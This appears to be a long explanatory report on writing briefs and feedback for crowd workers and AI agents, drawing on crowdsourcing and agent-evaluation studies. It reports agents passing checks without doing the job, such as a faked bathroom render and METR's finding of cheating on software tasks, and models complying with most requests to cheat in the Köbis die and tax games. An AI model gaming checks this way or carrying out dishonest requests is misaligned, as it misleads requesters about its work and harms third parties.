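Expert feedback got workers to revise more. One worker's review of an iPod Touch received a rating of 5 and met four of the ten criteria. According to the assessment, it didn't give the full product name, discuss the product's value or list both good and bad points. After the worker added these, the review received a 7 and met seven criteria. Most revisions improved less. A freelance copy editor who compared versions from both assessment groups, without knowing which came first, gave the originals an average of 5.58 and the revisions 5.87.

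The researcher spent about 60 hours over seven days assessing reviews from all three groups, including workers who never saw their assessments. That is about four minutes for each of the 881 reviews that weren't plagiarised, compared with the six minutes or so it took to write one. At $30 an hour, four minutes cost $2, eight times the 25 cents the worker earned for the review. A requester who needs hundreds of reviews would do better to write the rubric and let workers apply it.

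Self-assessment improved the work, but the requester shouldn't trust the scores workers give themselves. Workers rated their reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated the same reviews 6.1, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly related.

### Comments on a paragraph

A rubric suits a task where every good result has the same features. When someone is rewriting a text, the most useful comment depends on what is wrong with that text. Salehi and colleagues compared five ways for a requester to comment on a paragraph. Torres, in *Examined Methods*, lists them as answering general questions, answering specific questions, making free comments and edits, highlighting strengths and weaknesses, and naming the main problem.

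According to 1cademy's *Study 1 (Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks)*, a reader's summary of the work, the researchers created 66 mediocre paragraphs and used each method to collect comments on them. Naming the main problem produced the largest average gain for weak paragraphs. Highlighting and specific questions helped weak paragraphs least because both tie the requester to the existing wording, and marking a paragraph's best sentence doesn't help much if its argument is wrong.

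Requesters can raise any problem in free comments, but 1cademy's *Practical implications* reports that they often used them for small fixes and didn't mention the major problem. A form with a field only for the main problem prevents this. The kinds of feedback that took requesters the most effort weren't always the most valuable.

Limited feedback could be counterproductive when a paragraph was already good. This is likely because workers who receive a comment feel obliged to change something, and changes can more easily make a good paragraph worse. A requester who is happy with a draft should probably say so instead of looking for something to criticise.

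According to 1cademy's *Result*, the researchers combined these findings in a writing system that took requesters an average of 10.6 minutes. The requesters, who were also researchers, found that the paragraphs matched what they would have written in content but not in style. They were willing to use the system for a blog post but not for professional writing.

### Whether agents can check their own work

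Language models improve their answers very little when they are only asked to improve them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, which the model didn't see. When models could revise their answers over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached only 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse.

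When the researchers told the models which criteria they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4%. The models could fix their mistakes but needed help finding them. The researchers wrote most checklists from reference answers, so some of the criteria probably gave away part of the answer. A real requester's comment often does too, so the result is still relevant.

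Models did better at revising without feedback on a maths competition, where Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers. A model can check a calculation without any information about the person who asked for it, but rereading a summary won't show it that a shop owner wanted dates in a different format.

Dow and colleagues made a slightly different comparison, because their workers had the rubric in front of them when they judged their own reviews. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to it. The researchers collected corrections that people had given coding agents in real sessions, such as to delete temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models 19 new tasks and checked 29 of these preferences. The agents followed 54.0% of the relevant preferences when these were written as plain rules, and 70.1% when the researchers added explicit criteria and checked the agents'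 work against them during the task.

Like the Shepherd workers, the agents did better when someone or something checked their work against the criteria. An agent may read a rule, repeat it in its plan and still not follow it. But a separate checker judged the work in this test, so the test doesn't show that agents benefit from assessing their own work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states as a premise, without measuring it, that a model tends to approve its own reasoning. The Shepherd workers also overrated themselves and still improved. Until someone tests self-assessment with agents, it seems safer to have a program or a second model apply the rubric.

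The rubric still has to cover what the requester wants. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) provides a rubric for research agents that grades finding sources, reasoning and other general qualities. Its top grade for sources requires targeted, high-quality evidence for every key claim. That standard would suit almost any research report, but a report written for the wrong reader could still meet it.

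A model can also write a more specific rubric for each job. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) does this for programming tasks, after the model has looked through the project. Most of the judgements were useful, but some criteria were redundant or too specific, and the paper recommends that a person review them. The review could also expose a gap in the brief. The shop owner might not notice that the brief never mentions refunds, but would object to a criterion that every summary must end with a refund.

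### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Feedback gives an agent new requirements after it has started work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects language models. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and summarising documents. One instruction was to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long he needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts over several messages.

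Fifteen models performed 39% worse on average when the pieces arrived one at a time. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on those early answers even after the user supplied the missing information. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. Translating a document a few sentences at a time did not cause it, since new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones.

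Newer models have improved, but how much depends on the test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the experiment with newer models and found an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found much smaller losses when users added requirements late. It also tested cases where users changed a detail, such as New York to Brooklyn, or switched to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 got the final task right, in percent.

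| Task | All in one message | Two details added later | Two details changed | Two switches of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99 | 96 | 97 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Search | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Software repair | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Changing a detail is the closest of these to ordinary feedback, and it did little harm. The software repair score was even higher with this change, but only by two tasks out of 50. Small samples may also explain why adding details hurt search more than all six changes together. Some other models scored zero on software repair after all six changes. GPT-5.1, for one, used up its limited number of tool calls, so its score may reflect that limit more than its grasp of the request.

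It isn't clear why late details lowered GPT-5.5's scores by only a few points on most tasks when the repeat of the original experiment found a drop of about a third. Tack and colleagues added only two details, while the original experiment split each instruction as finely as possible. But that experiment's test with two messages suggests that the number of pieces isn't the whole explanation. The studies also used different tasks and models, and neither had human participants for comparison.

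A model's own earlier output seems to be a bigger problem than forgetting. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5 still gave 94% of its originally correct answers deep into a long conversation, although several smaller models did much worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models lean too heavily on their past replies, so mistakes carry over from one turn to the next. In *Feedback That Backfires*, very small models repeated failed commands mostly because the commands were now in the text.

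A correction can also damage parts of the work that were already right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, mostly older ones, as requirements built up over eight turns. Between 40 and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. A requester who checks only whether the agent made the latest change would miss these losses. Rerunning the whole rubric after each round would catch the ones it covers.

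### Starting again with a better brief

Repeating earlier requirements helps somewhat. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 59% when the requirements arrived in separate messages, 65% when each message repeated everything so far, and 91% when it got all the requirements in one message at the start. After two switches of task, restating everything the user currently wanted raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message.

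Laban and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then pasting that message into a new conversation. Like a trial run, this turns the feedback into a revised brief. Starting over would be expensive with a crowd worker, who would expect pay for writing the review a second time, but an agent can often redo a short job for a few cents. Starting over makes less sense after hours of mostly good work. In that case, the requester could include the draft with the complete brief in the new conversation, though the agent may copy mistakes from the draft.

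The requester needs to check the summary before reusing it, because an agent that has lost track of the task will give its replacement the wrong instructions. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after the user added two details late, 96% after the user changed two details, and only 82% after the user switched tasks twice.

### Whether a correction lasts

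The workers in Shepherd applied what they learned from one review to the next, so a worker who left a product's value out of the second review didn't need a reminder to include it in the third. Dow and colleagues didn't measure whether this lasted beyond the six reviews. When a worker leaves, the requester has to teach the same lesson to the next one.

A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations in this way, because using the model doesn't change the internal numbers set during training. Within a conversation, the agent can use a correction because it is still part of the text the model reads. A new conversation starts without that correction unless someone has saved it in a file or a memory system, or the developer has trained the model on it.

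Saving a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents happened to satisfy 31.6% of the preferences without any record of them. A memory system called Mem0, which stores past corrections and retrieves those that seem relevant, raised this to 42.5%. Giving the agent all the rules raised it to 55.0%, so retrieval lost some of the benefit. Giving it only the relevant rules made no real difference compared with giving it all of them.

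Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, a system that turns users' corrections into rules and, where possible, automatic checks. They tested it with simulated users who corrected an agent on some tasks and then left it to do others alone. On one set of office-style tests, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 100% of preferences without a memory, 93% with Mem0 and 39% with TellOnce. On travel planning, the figures were 56%, 48% and 13%. The quality of the work stayed about the same, so an agent can complete a task well and still ignore its user's earlier corrections.

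Some corrections should apply only to the current task. If the shop owner writes "leave out the refund" about one email, the agent could save a rule that removes refunds from every summary. A person would usually see from the email that the customer had withdrawn the request. *MindMemOS* (2026), another memory system, tries to exclude such corrections from memory, and TellOnce records where each rule applies and any exceptions. Both still have to infer where a correction applies from what may be a very short comment. The owner can make this clear by adding "in this email only" or "from now on".

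Mistakes that an agent has saved are also hard to correct in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had accepted users' claims and might save them in notes for later use. Without a correction, an agent called Hermes failed at later work on the same subject 36.3% of the time. Taking the claim back in conversation lowered the failure rate only to 33.6%, while telling the agent to edit its notes lowered it to 30.3%. A second agent showed the same pattern. A requester who changes their mind should therefore ask to see the saved rule and correct it there, since the agent may agree with the new instruction but still read the old one at the start of every task.

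## Dividing a task among several workers

A requester with a long job can split it into parts and write a short brief for each. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) gives a good reason to do so. Soylent was an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent text to Mechanical Turk workers. One feature let writers request any kind of help in their own words. Ten people new to the system and one of the researchers used it to write requests for five jobs. On average, 88% of the workers understood the request and made an honest attempt at it, and 71% returned flawless work.

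Misunderstandings typically came from requests with two requirements. In one job, workers had to find a picture to go with a paragraph and show that the picture's licence allowed reuse. Some stopped reading once they knew they needed a picture, so they found one but skipped the licence. If the requester had posted "find a picture" and "check this picture's licence" as separate tasks, each would have had only one requirement.

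Splitting a job also makes it easier to lose sight of its purpose. Suppose the shop owner divides the work on the 300 customer emails between two workers. The first lists the product, the fault and the customer's request, and the second turns each list into a one-line summary without seeing the email. One customer wants a replacement toaster because the lever sticks, and adds further down that the plug gets hot. The first worker enters "toaster, lever sticks, wants replacement", and the second summarizes that. Both followed their instructions, but the summary omits the hot plug. Neither worker knew that the support team uses the summaries to decide whom to call first.

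### Find, Fix and Verify

After dozens of experiments on Mechanical Turk, Bernstein and colleagues developed a way to divide editing work. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of their results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did too little, such as one who was asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men* and corrected a single character. Others did too much, such as one who was asked to reword a phrase and replaced one adjective with ten. Bernstein and colleagues think both kinds of worker wanted to show that they had done the job but had no clear guidance on how much to do.

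Their method, Find-Fix-Verify, gives each stage a narrower question. When a writer wants a paragraph shortened, it works like this:

1. **Find.** Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and the system keeps any passage that at least two of them marked. This guards against reading "edit this paragraph" as "change something in this paragraph". A worker who both chose and fixed the problems could pick the easiest one and stop.
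2. **Fix.** Five workers see the whole paragraph with one passage highlighted, and can edit only that passage. They also vote on whether to cut it altogether. This guards against reading the request too broadly, since nobody can reformat the paragraph or rewrite its other sentences.
3. **Verify.** Five workers who took no part in Fix compare the rewrites. Each has to pick out at least one with a language error and at least one that changes the meaning, and a majority vote removes the bad ones. This guards against rewrites that misrepresent the text, like the edit by one proofreader who turned *Of Mice and Men* into a film.

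In a test, the system cut five texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length. An average paragraph cost $1.41 and took just under two minutes of work, plus about 18 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks.

The researchers then checked the grammar of all 126 suggested cuts and rewrites:

| | Kept by Verify | Removed by Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 74 | 15 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 19 |

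The vote lowered the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to 20%, but it also removed 15 good ones. That is a modest improvement for a stage that took more than a quarter of the money. Verify looked more useful in proofreading, where it had to choose the best correction. Although 45% of the proposed corrections were ungrammatical, the system fixed 29 of the 33 errors it found. Bernstein and colleagues didn't have single workers edit the same paragraphs from start to finish, so the test shows that the method produces usable edits but not how much dividing the work improved them.

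Some of the remaining mistakes came from dividing the task. One technical sentence described each of two parts of a number and then gave the part's name in brackets. Two workers each shortened half of the sentence. One kept the description and cut the name, while the other kept the name and cut the description. Either choice would have been fine if both workers had made it, but neither could see what the other was doing.

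Other edits went against the author's wishes. Workers sometimes deleted phrases like "In this paper we argue that", which academics use to signal their main claim. They also replaced the triple dashes that one author evidently liked. Another vote on the edits wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the voters know no more about the author's preferences than the workers who made them. Soylent partly made up for this by showing the author several versions to choose from.

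### Letting workers divide the job

Find-Fix-Verify needs someone to design the stages in advance, which is a lot to expect of a busy requester. Turkomatic, a system that Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, had the crowd do this planning too. Workers broke a complex job into smaller tasks, other workers did those tasks, and the requester could watch and edit the plan as it developed. Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful, but the results improved substantially when the requester corrected the plan or asked for new solutions.

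*Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, gives a likely reason why earlier systems of this kind had trouble. Workers who have to plan their own work often lack the context to do it well, so they make inconsistent or illogical changes. Someone who sees only "write the second paragraph" can divide that task further, but can't tell whether the essay needs a second paragraph. The requester can, so a small correction from them to the plan may help more than careful work on the parts.

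### Plans that turn out to be wrong

Even a requester who designs the stages well must foresee what the job will involve. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine argued in 2017 that this is impossible for complex work, based on case studies of small crowd teams building web software. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a reader's notes on such teams, reports that workers sometimes found a better solution but couldn't adopt it because the workflow was fixed. Since each person could complete a step alone, workers also tended to focus on their own step and lose sight of the final product.

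1cademy's *Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies* (2021) reports that people at different stages of a workflow had little contact, so they were more likely to choose a design that didn't suit the next stage. If one person dropped out, everyone further along had to wait for a replacement. Teams organised by role, whose members worked at the same time and talked to each other, coped better with mistakes and emergencies.

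These observations come from a handful of teams, so they show how a fixed plan can fail but not how often it does. They also don't justify having no plan. 1cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021) notes that the structure was still important, and that the difficulty is combining it with flexibility.

Valentine and colleagues first ran pilots in which teams of experts followed fixed workflows. The pilots kept failing at open-ended goals because nobody could break the goals down completely in advance. The researchers then built Foundry, a website where a leader creates roles, arranges them in a hierarchy and hires people from Upwork to fill them. Anyone in the organisation can copy the current plan, edit its tasks, roles or deadlines, and submit the changes to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects them. New members get a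 walkthrough of less than five minutes that covers their responsibilities, the work they will receive from others and the organisation's purpose.

Three leaders without expertise in crowd work each had six weeks to finish a project. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to the hospital before they arrived. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops. Together they employed 93 crowd workers for a total of 3,261 hours. All three projects finished to their leaders' satisfaction, and outside experts rated the products at least average for their kind.

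The plans changed constantly, as the table shows.

| Project | Cost | Changes to the plan | By leaders | By team leads | By other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 335 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Card game | $6,650 | 113 | 21.2% | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Workshop website | $36,604 | 118 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 15.3% |

Some of the changes corrected the division of work. The card game's leaders hired twelve poets to write a short verse for each card, which was quick and produced a range of ideas. When they read the results, the leaders realised they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to turn the verses into a set. No single poet could have seen the inconsistency, and the leaders apparently hadn't known beforehand that they cared about it.

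Other changes came from learning more about the goal. The medical student showed an early version of the ambulance app to local users and learned from their comments that it had to handle the most serious injuries differently. The team leads added 15 tasks for the redesign. If the workflow had been fixed on the first day, the team would have built an app that handled those injuries wrongly.

According to the table, team leads made most of the 566 changes, leaders made about 22%, and ordinary workers made only about 9%. (The paper's text reverses the last two percentages, but that doesn't fit its own breakdown by project.) Team leads knew more about the whole project than the workers did and more about the details than the leader did. So the experiment is better evidence for having people in the middle who can revise the plan than for letting everyone revise it.

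Valentine and colleagues wanted to show that such organisations could do complex work at all. They had no comparison group, so their three successes can't show that a flexible organisation does better than a fixed workflow, or than one good freelancer with the same budget. Some workers also complained that being able to change everything had become a substitute for planning, and wanted more preparation followed by fewer, smaller changes.

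Requesters can get some of this flexibility with less effort. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) proposes several measures, including a "panic button" for workers who think a task's design is wrong, a way to return work to an earlier stage, and telling workers how the stages fit together and what assumptions the plan rests on. For the shop's emails, one sentence could explain that the support team will use the summaries to decide which customers to call first.

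### Models in place of workers

When language models became good enough to do microtasks, researchers tried them in the old crowdsourcing workflows, chaining calls to a model so that the output of one became part of the input to the next. In 2023, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had students rebuild six of these workflows this way, with mixed success. The project highlighted how differently people and models respond to instructions.

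In the same year, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues surveyed 107 papers on crowd workflows and model chains. They rebuilt three workflows as model chains: Soylent's text shortening; Cascade, which sorts items into a system of categories; and Mechanical Novel, which writes short stories by alternating between choosing a goal for the story and making the edits to reach it. Crowd workers who rated the stories preferred those from the story chain to those from a single prompt. The chain also gave users more precise control over what went into a story.

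But a workflow that compensated for human weaknesses didn't automatically compensate for a model's. Find-Fix-Verify, for instance, relies on five people producing different rewrites and other people judging them. With a model, the designer has to ask for variety (see the section on trial runs). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that chains also had to allow for models' limited ability to check their own output. As with crowd workers, a mistake in an early step could spread through the later ones.

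These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models of 2023 often failed at long jobs, so someone had to break the work into small steps. An agent of late 2026 can frequently do a day's programming from one brief, so requesters have less reason to divide a job just to make it manageable. The remaining practical reasons to divide it are speed, since several agents can work at once, and the value of a separate check.

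### Agents that brief other agents

Agents now often divide tasks themselves. A lead agent splits the job, writes a brief for each part and starts other agents, usually called subagents, to do the work. In many systems, a subagent starts with only its brief and the tools it needs, so it lacks anything the requester told the lead agent that the brief leaves out.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 while building a research system of this kind. At first, the lead agent wrote short instructions, such as one to research the computer chip shortage, and subagents misread them or repeated each other's searches. In one case, a subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. The developers then had the lead agent write fuller briefs that gave each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and a boundary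 between its part and the others'. Anthropic reported that this helped, but this was one company's account of its own product, and it did not isolate the effect of the fuller briefs.

A requester with a single worker never has to specify the boundary. Soylent set it by letting each worker edit only one passage. That stopped workers from interfering with each other, but didn't make their edits fit together, as the mismatched halves of the technical sentence show. Subagents that write different parts of a program have the same problem if, for example, one stores dates as text and another expects numbers. Their briefs have to specify whatever the parts share.

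A lead agent can also misstate the goal, as GPT-5.1 sometimes did in the tests by Tack and colleagues after the user had switched tasks. If the lead agent makes that mistake before it writes the briefs, every subagent works towards the wrong goal. Their results may still agree, and then comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

More requirements get lost when subagents start subagents of their own, because each level can rewrite the brief. Suppose each rewriting has a 95% chance of preserving any given requirement, and the losses are independent. After three rewritings, a requirement has an 86% chance of surviving (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), and a brief's ten requirements would all reach the last agent only about 21% of the time. Real losses are unlikely to be so regular, but the calculation shows why a small omission rate matters more in a deep hierarchy than in a flat one.

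One precaution is to give every subagent the requester's original words along with its own part of the job. However, a subagent that sees the whole brief may start on another subagent's part, so the lead agent's instructions should make clear which text is background and which is the task.

The requester can also ask to see the briefs before the subagents start. The shop owner might not think to mention the hot plug in advance, but could notice that the brief for listing faults asks for only one fault per email.

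## How an AI agent differs from a paid worker

Crowd workers chose their tasks and did them for money, whereas an AI agent works on whatever task it receives and earns nothing. Many crowdsourcing findings depend on what workers wanted and what they were free to do, so some don't apply to agents and others matter more.

### Pay and purpose

Much of the research on crowd work treated low effort as the main problem. Wu and Quinn noted in 2017 that studies of incentives and optimization algorithms had long dominated research on quality. In their view, these studies assumed that workers were lazy and would do poor work unless rewards discouraged it.

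Workers said they responded to rewards. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, analysed survey responses from 148 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 73.0% said bonuses made them try harder, and 49.3% said higher pay did. Some said a bonus only worked if they trusted the requester to pay it. Very high pay could backfire, because workers rushed to finish as many tasks as possible before others took them.

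A requester can't motivate an agent in any of these ways, and an agent loses nothing when the requester rejects its work. The closest thing to a bonus is paying the developer for a setting that makes the model reason for longer. The findings on pay, bonuses and rejection are therefore of little use with agents. Those on instructions and questions matter more, because the requester has fewer other ways to improve the work.

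Crowd workers also cared what their work was for. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) paid 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that the work would help researchers identify tumour cells, and thanked them for it. They told a second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". They told a third group the same, but added that nobody would keep their work. Pay started at 10 cents for the first image and fell to 2 cents.

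| | Told the purpose | Not told the purpose | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Finished at least five images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose got more people to start and to keep going, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Workers who expected the requester to discard their work did about as much of it as those who simply weren't told the purpose, but significantly less accurately. Chandler and Kapelner point out that these workers had no reason to be careful if nobody was going to check.

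These are all effects on effort. The experiment was unlikely to find an effect on understanding. Every worker watched a video explaining exactly what to click and passed a quiz on it, and learning that the objects are tumour cells doesn't make it much easier to click on their centres.

Knowing a task's purpose should help understanding more when the instructions leave a choice open. Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have helped with questions they found confusing, such as rating the sentiment of a text. The most common answer was the purpose of the question, at 69.1%, ahead of more context at 50.0%. Their answers show only what they believed would help, but they fit the example of the shop's emails. Someone who knows that the support team uses the summaries to decide whom to call first has a reason to mention the hot plug.

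An agent doesn't need encouragement, but it can use a task's purpose to settle choices the brief leaves open. The professionals studied by Petridis and colleagues liked not having to motivate or thank an AI. A requester who thinks of the purpose as encouragement might therefore leave it out of an agent's brief. The participants mostly avoided this mistake, telling the AI as well as colleagues why the project mattered. Nobody in these studies gave an agent the same brief with and without the purpose, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

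### Passing the check without doing the job

Crowd workers sometimes satisfied a requester's check in a way that defeated its purpose. For example, some requesters set a minimum task time to keep workers from rushing, but workers told Huang and colleagues that they often did something else until the time was up.

Agents do similar things, though they have no wages to protect. Developers train them with rewards, which often depend on a test or grader that measures the goal imperfectly. If a shortcut earns the reward, training can make the shortcut more likely.

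The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface detail, so by approving the picture, the client would have approved a bathroom that nobody had designed.

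This kind of behaviour is also common enough in programming to measure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the nonprofit METR tested public models in the same setting and found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any of the others.

The crowdsourcing advice to check the work therefore applies to agents too, but a trap question isn't enough because it only catches a worker who isn't reading. An agent may read every word and still deliver something that only looks right, so the requester has to check that the result works for its intended purpose. In the bathroom project, that means opening the 3D model. The requester can also define the shortcut as a failure in the brief, for example by requiring that every picture come from the delivered model.

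### Work that nobody turns down

Crowd workers who avoid a task give the requester an early warning that something is wrong. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 26.3% of workers said that difficulty in understanding a task affected whether they started it, and 31.6% said it affected how much effort they put in. Workers also ranked clear instructions second only to pay when judging whether a requester was reasonable and reliable.

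Wu and Quinn found a similar link when workers rated screenshots of live tasks. How well a task specified the required data explained about 43% of the variation in how likely the raters said they were to accept it. But the same people gave both ratings, so a generous mood could have raised both, and the raters might not have accepted the tasks they said they would.

When workers quit a task, the requester had a warning that something was wrong, but the cause was always hard to identify. About a quarter of Chandler and Kapelner's workers left before finishing a single image, although the instructions were clear. The unpaid three-minute video and the quiz probably put many of them off. Workers also left far more often in India (33%) than in the United States (15%). A requester who saw only how many workers left couldn't have known whether to rewrite the instructions, shorten the video or raise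 the pay.

Agents give a much weaker warning of a poor brief than paid workers do. In the system-administration tests by Ji and colleagues, agents acted in most runs even when the request was vague. Some of the agents that held off asked a question instead, which is more useful to the requester than a worker's silent departure. But when an agent starts work, the requester learns almost nothing about the quality of the brief.

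Workers also sort themselves by skill when they decline jobs. A freelancer who can't animate doesn't usually apply for an animation job, so the requester chooses from people who think they can do it. Agents in the Remote Labor Index attempted projects well beyond their ability. For a brief that called for an eight-minute video, an agent submitted one that was eight seconds long. With agents, the requester has to judge whether they have the skills for the job.

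A requester can try to get the warning back by asking for it. Petridis and colleagues found that people expected an AI to choose one interpretation and commit to it, so they specified in their descriptions when it should stop. One participant told the AI to contact him as soon as it was uncertain instead of waiting for its daily report. He also wanted each report to include anything that had changed its thinking. Such instructions can change what an agent does. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about twice as many questions when a note described the user as waiting to answer as when it described the user as busy.

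### When the requester wants something dishonest

A crowd worker can also refuse a task on moral grounds. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game that rewards cheating. A participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports each one, earning from one cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6. Participants can report a 6 every time, whatever the die shows.

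In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Some chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. Others set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the program, and the results for those who did were very similar to those in the first.

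| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a broad goal | about 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write an instruction such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they can ask for profit and let the program work out which rolls to change. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they don't have to state exactly how to cheat.

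The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who set it one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. Random choice would have given 33% with the examples. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the scoring can't explain the whole difference.

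The crowd experiments didn't cover this kind of unstated intent. They rested on the assumption that a requester would fill a gap in the brief once someone pointed it out. Here, the requester may prefer to leave the gap open. To answer a question such as "Should I report numbers higher than the ones rolled?", they would have to either give up the plan or put it in writing, so they have a reason to prefer an agent that doesn't ask.

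Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write ordinary instructions for both a human agent and a language model. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. In the die game, people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to.

Human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. The models complied with about 95% in the die game and about 60% in a second game, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Both kinds of agent overwhelmingly complied with requests for honesty. Giving people the instructions meant for machines, and machines the ones meant for people, made no real difference, so the gap came from the agents rather than the wording.

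The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier, and the sums were tiny. Models from late 2026 may refuse more often, but that isn't certain, because GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

Köbis and colleagues tested three kinds of warning: a reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting rolls. They put the warnings either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of them. In the die game, the other three models still mostly cheated unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. An employer who wants to stop staff from misusing an agent should therefore name the forbidden act and not rely on general principles.

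Broad goals can also cause trouble for requesters who mean no harm. Köbis and colleagues mention a tool for writing product reviews that turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims. A person writing a review for a stranger might hesitate to invent a detail, and the requester may unknowingly count on that. With an agent, it is safer to write down limits that seem too obvious to mention to a person.

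### Telling a misreading from a lack of skill

Most crowd experiments used tasks that nearly any adult could do, so a wrong answer usually pointed to carelessness or a misunderstanding. An agent can also fail because it isn't capable of the task, in which case a better brief won't help.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can do paid work. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent got the brief and the client's files. Three people compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

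In October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise probably comes from better equipment, since the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work.

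Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems they found in about 400 evaluations of the early agents. A piece of work could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent between files | 14.8% |

The failure categories don't include misread intent, so these figures can't show how many failures it caused. Most of the examples, such as childlike drawings and robotic voices, suggest a lack of skill. Some floor plans didn't match the client's sketches, but the agent had those sketches, so the mismatch didn't come from a gap in the brief either.

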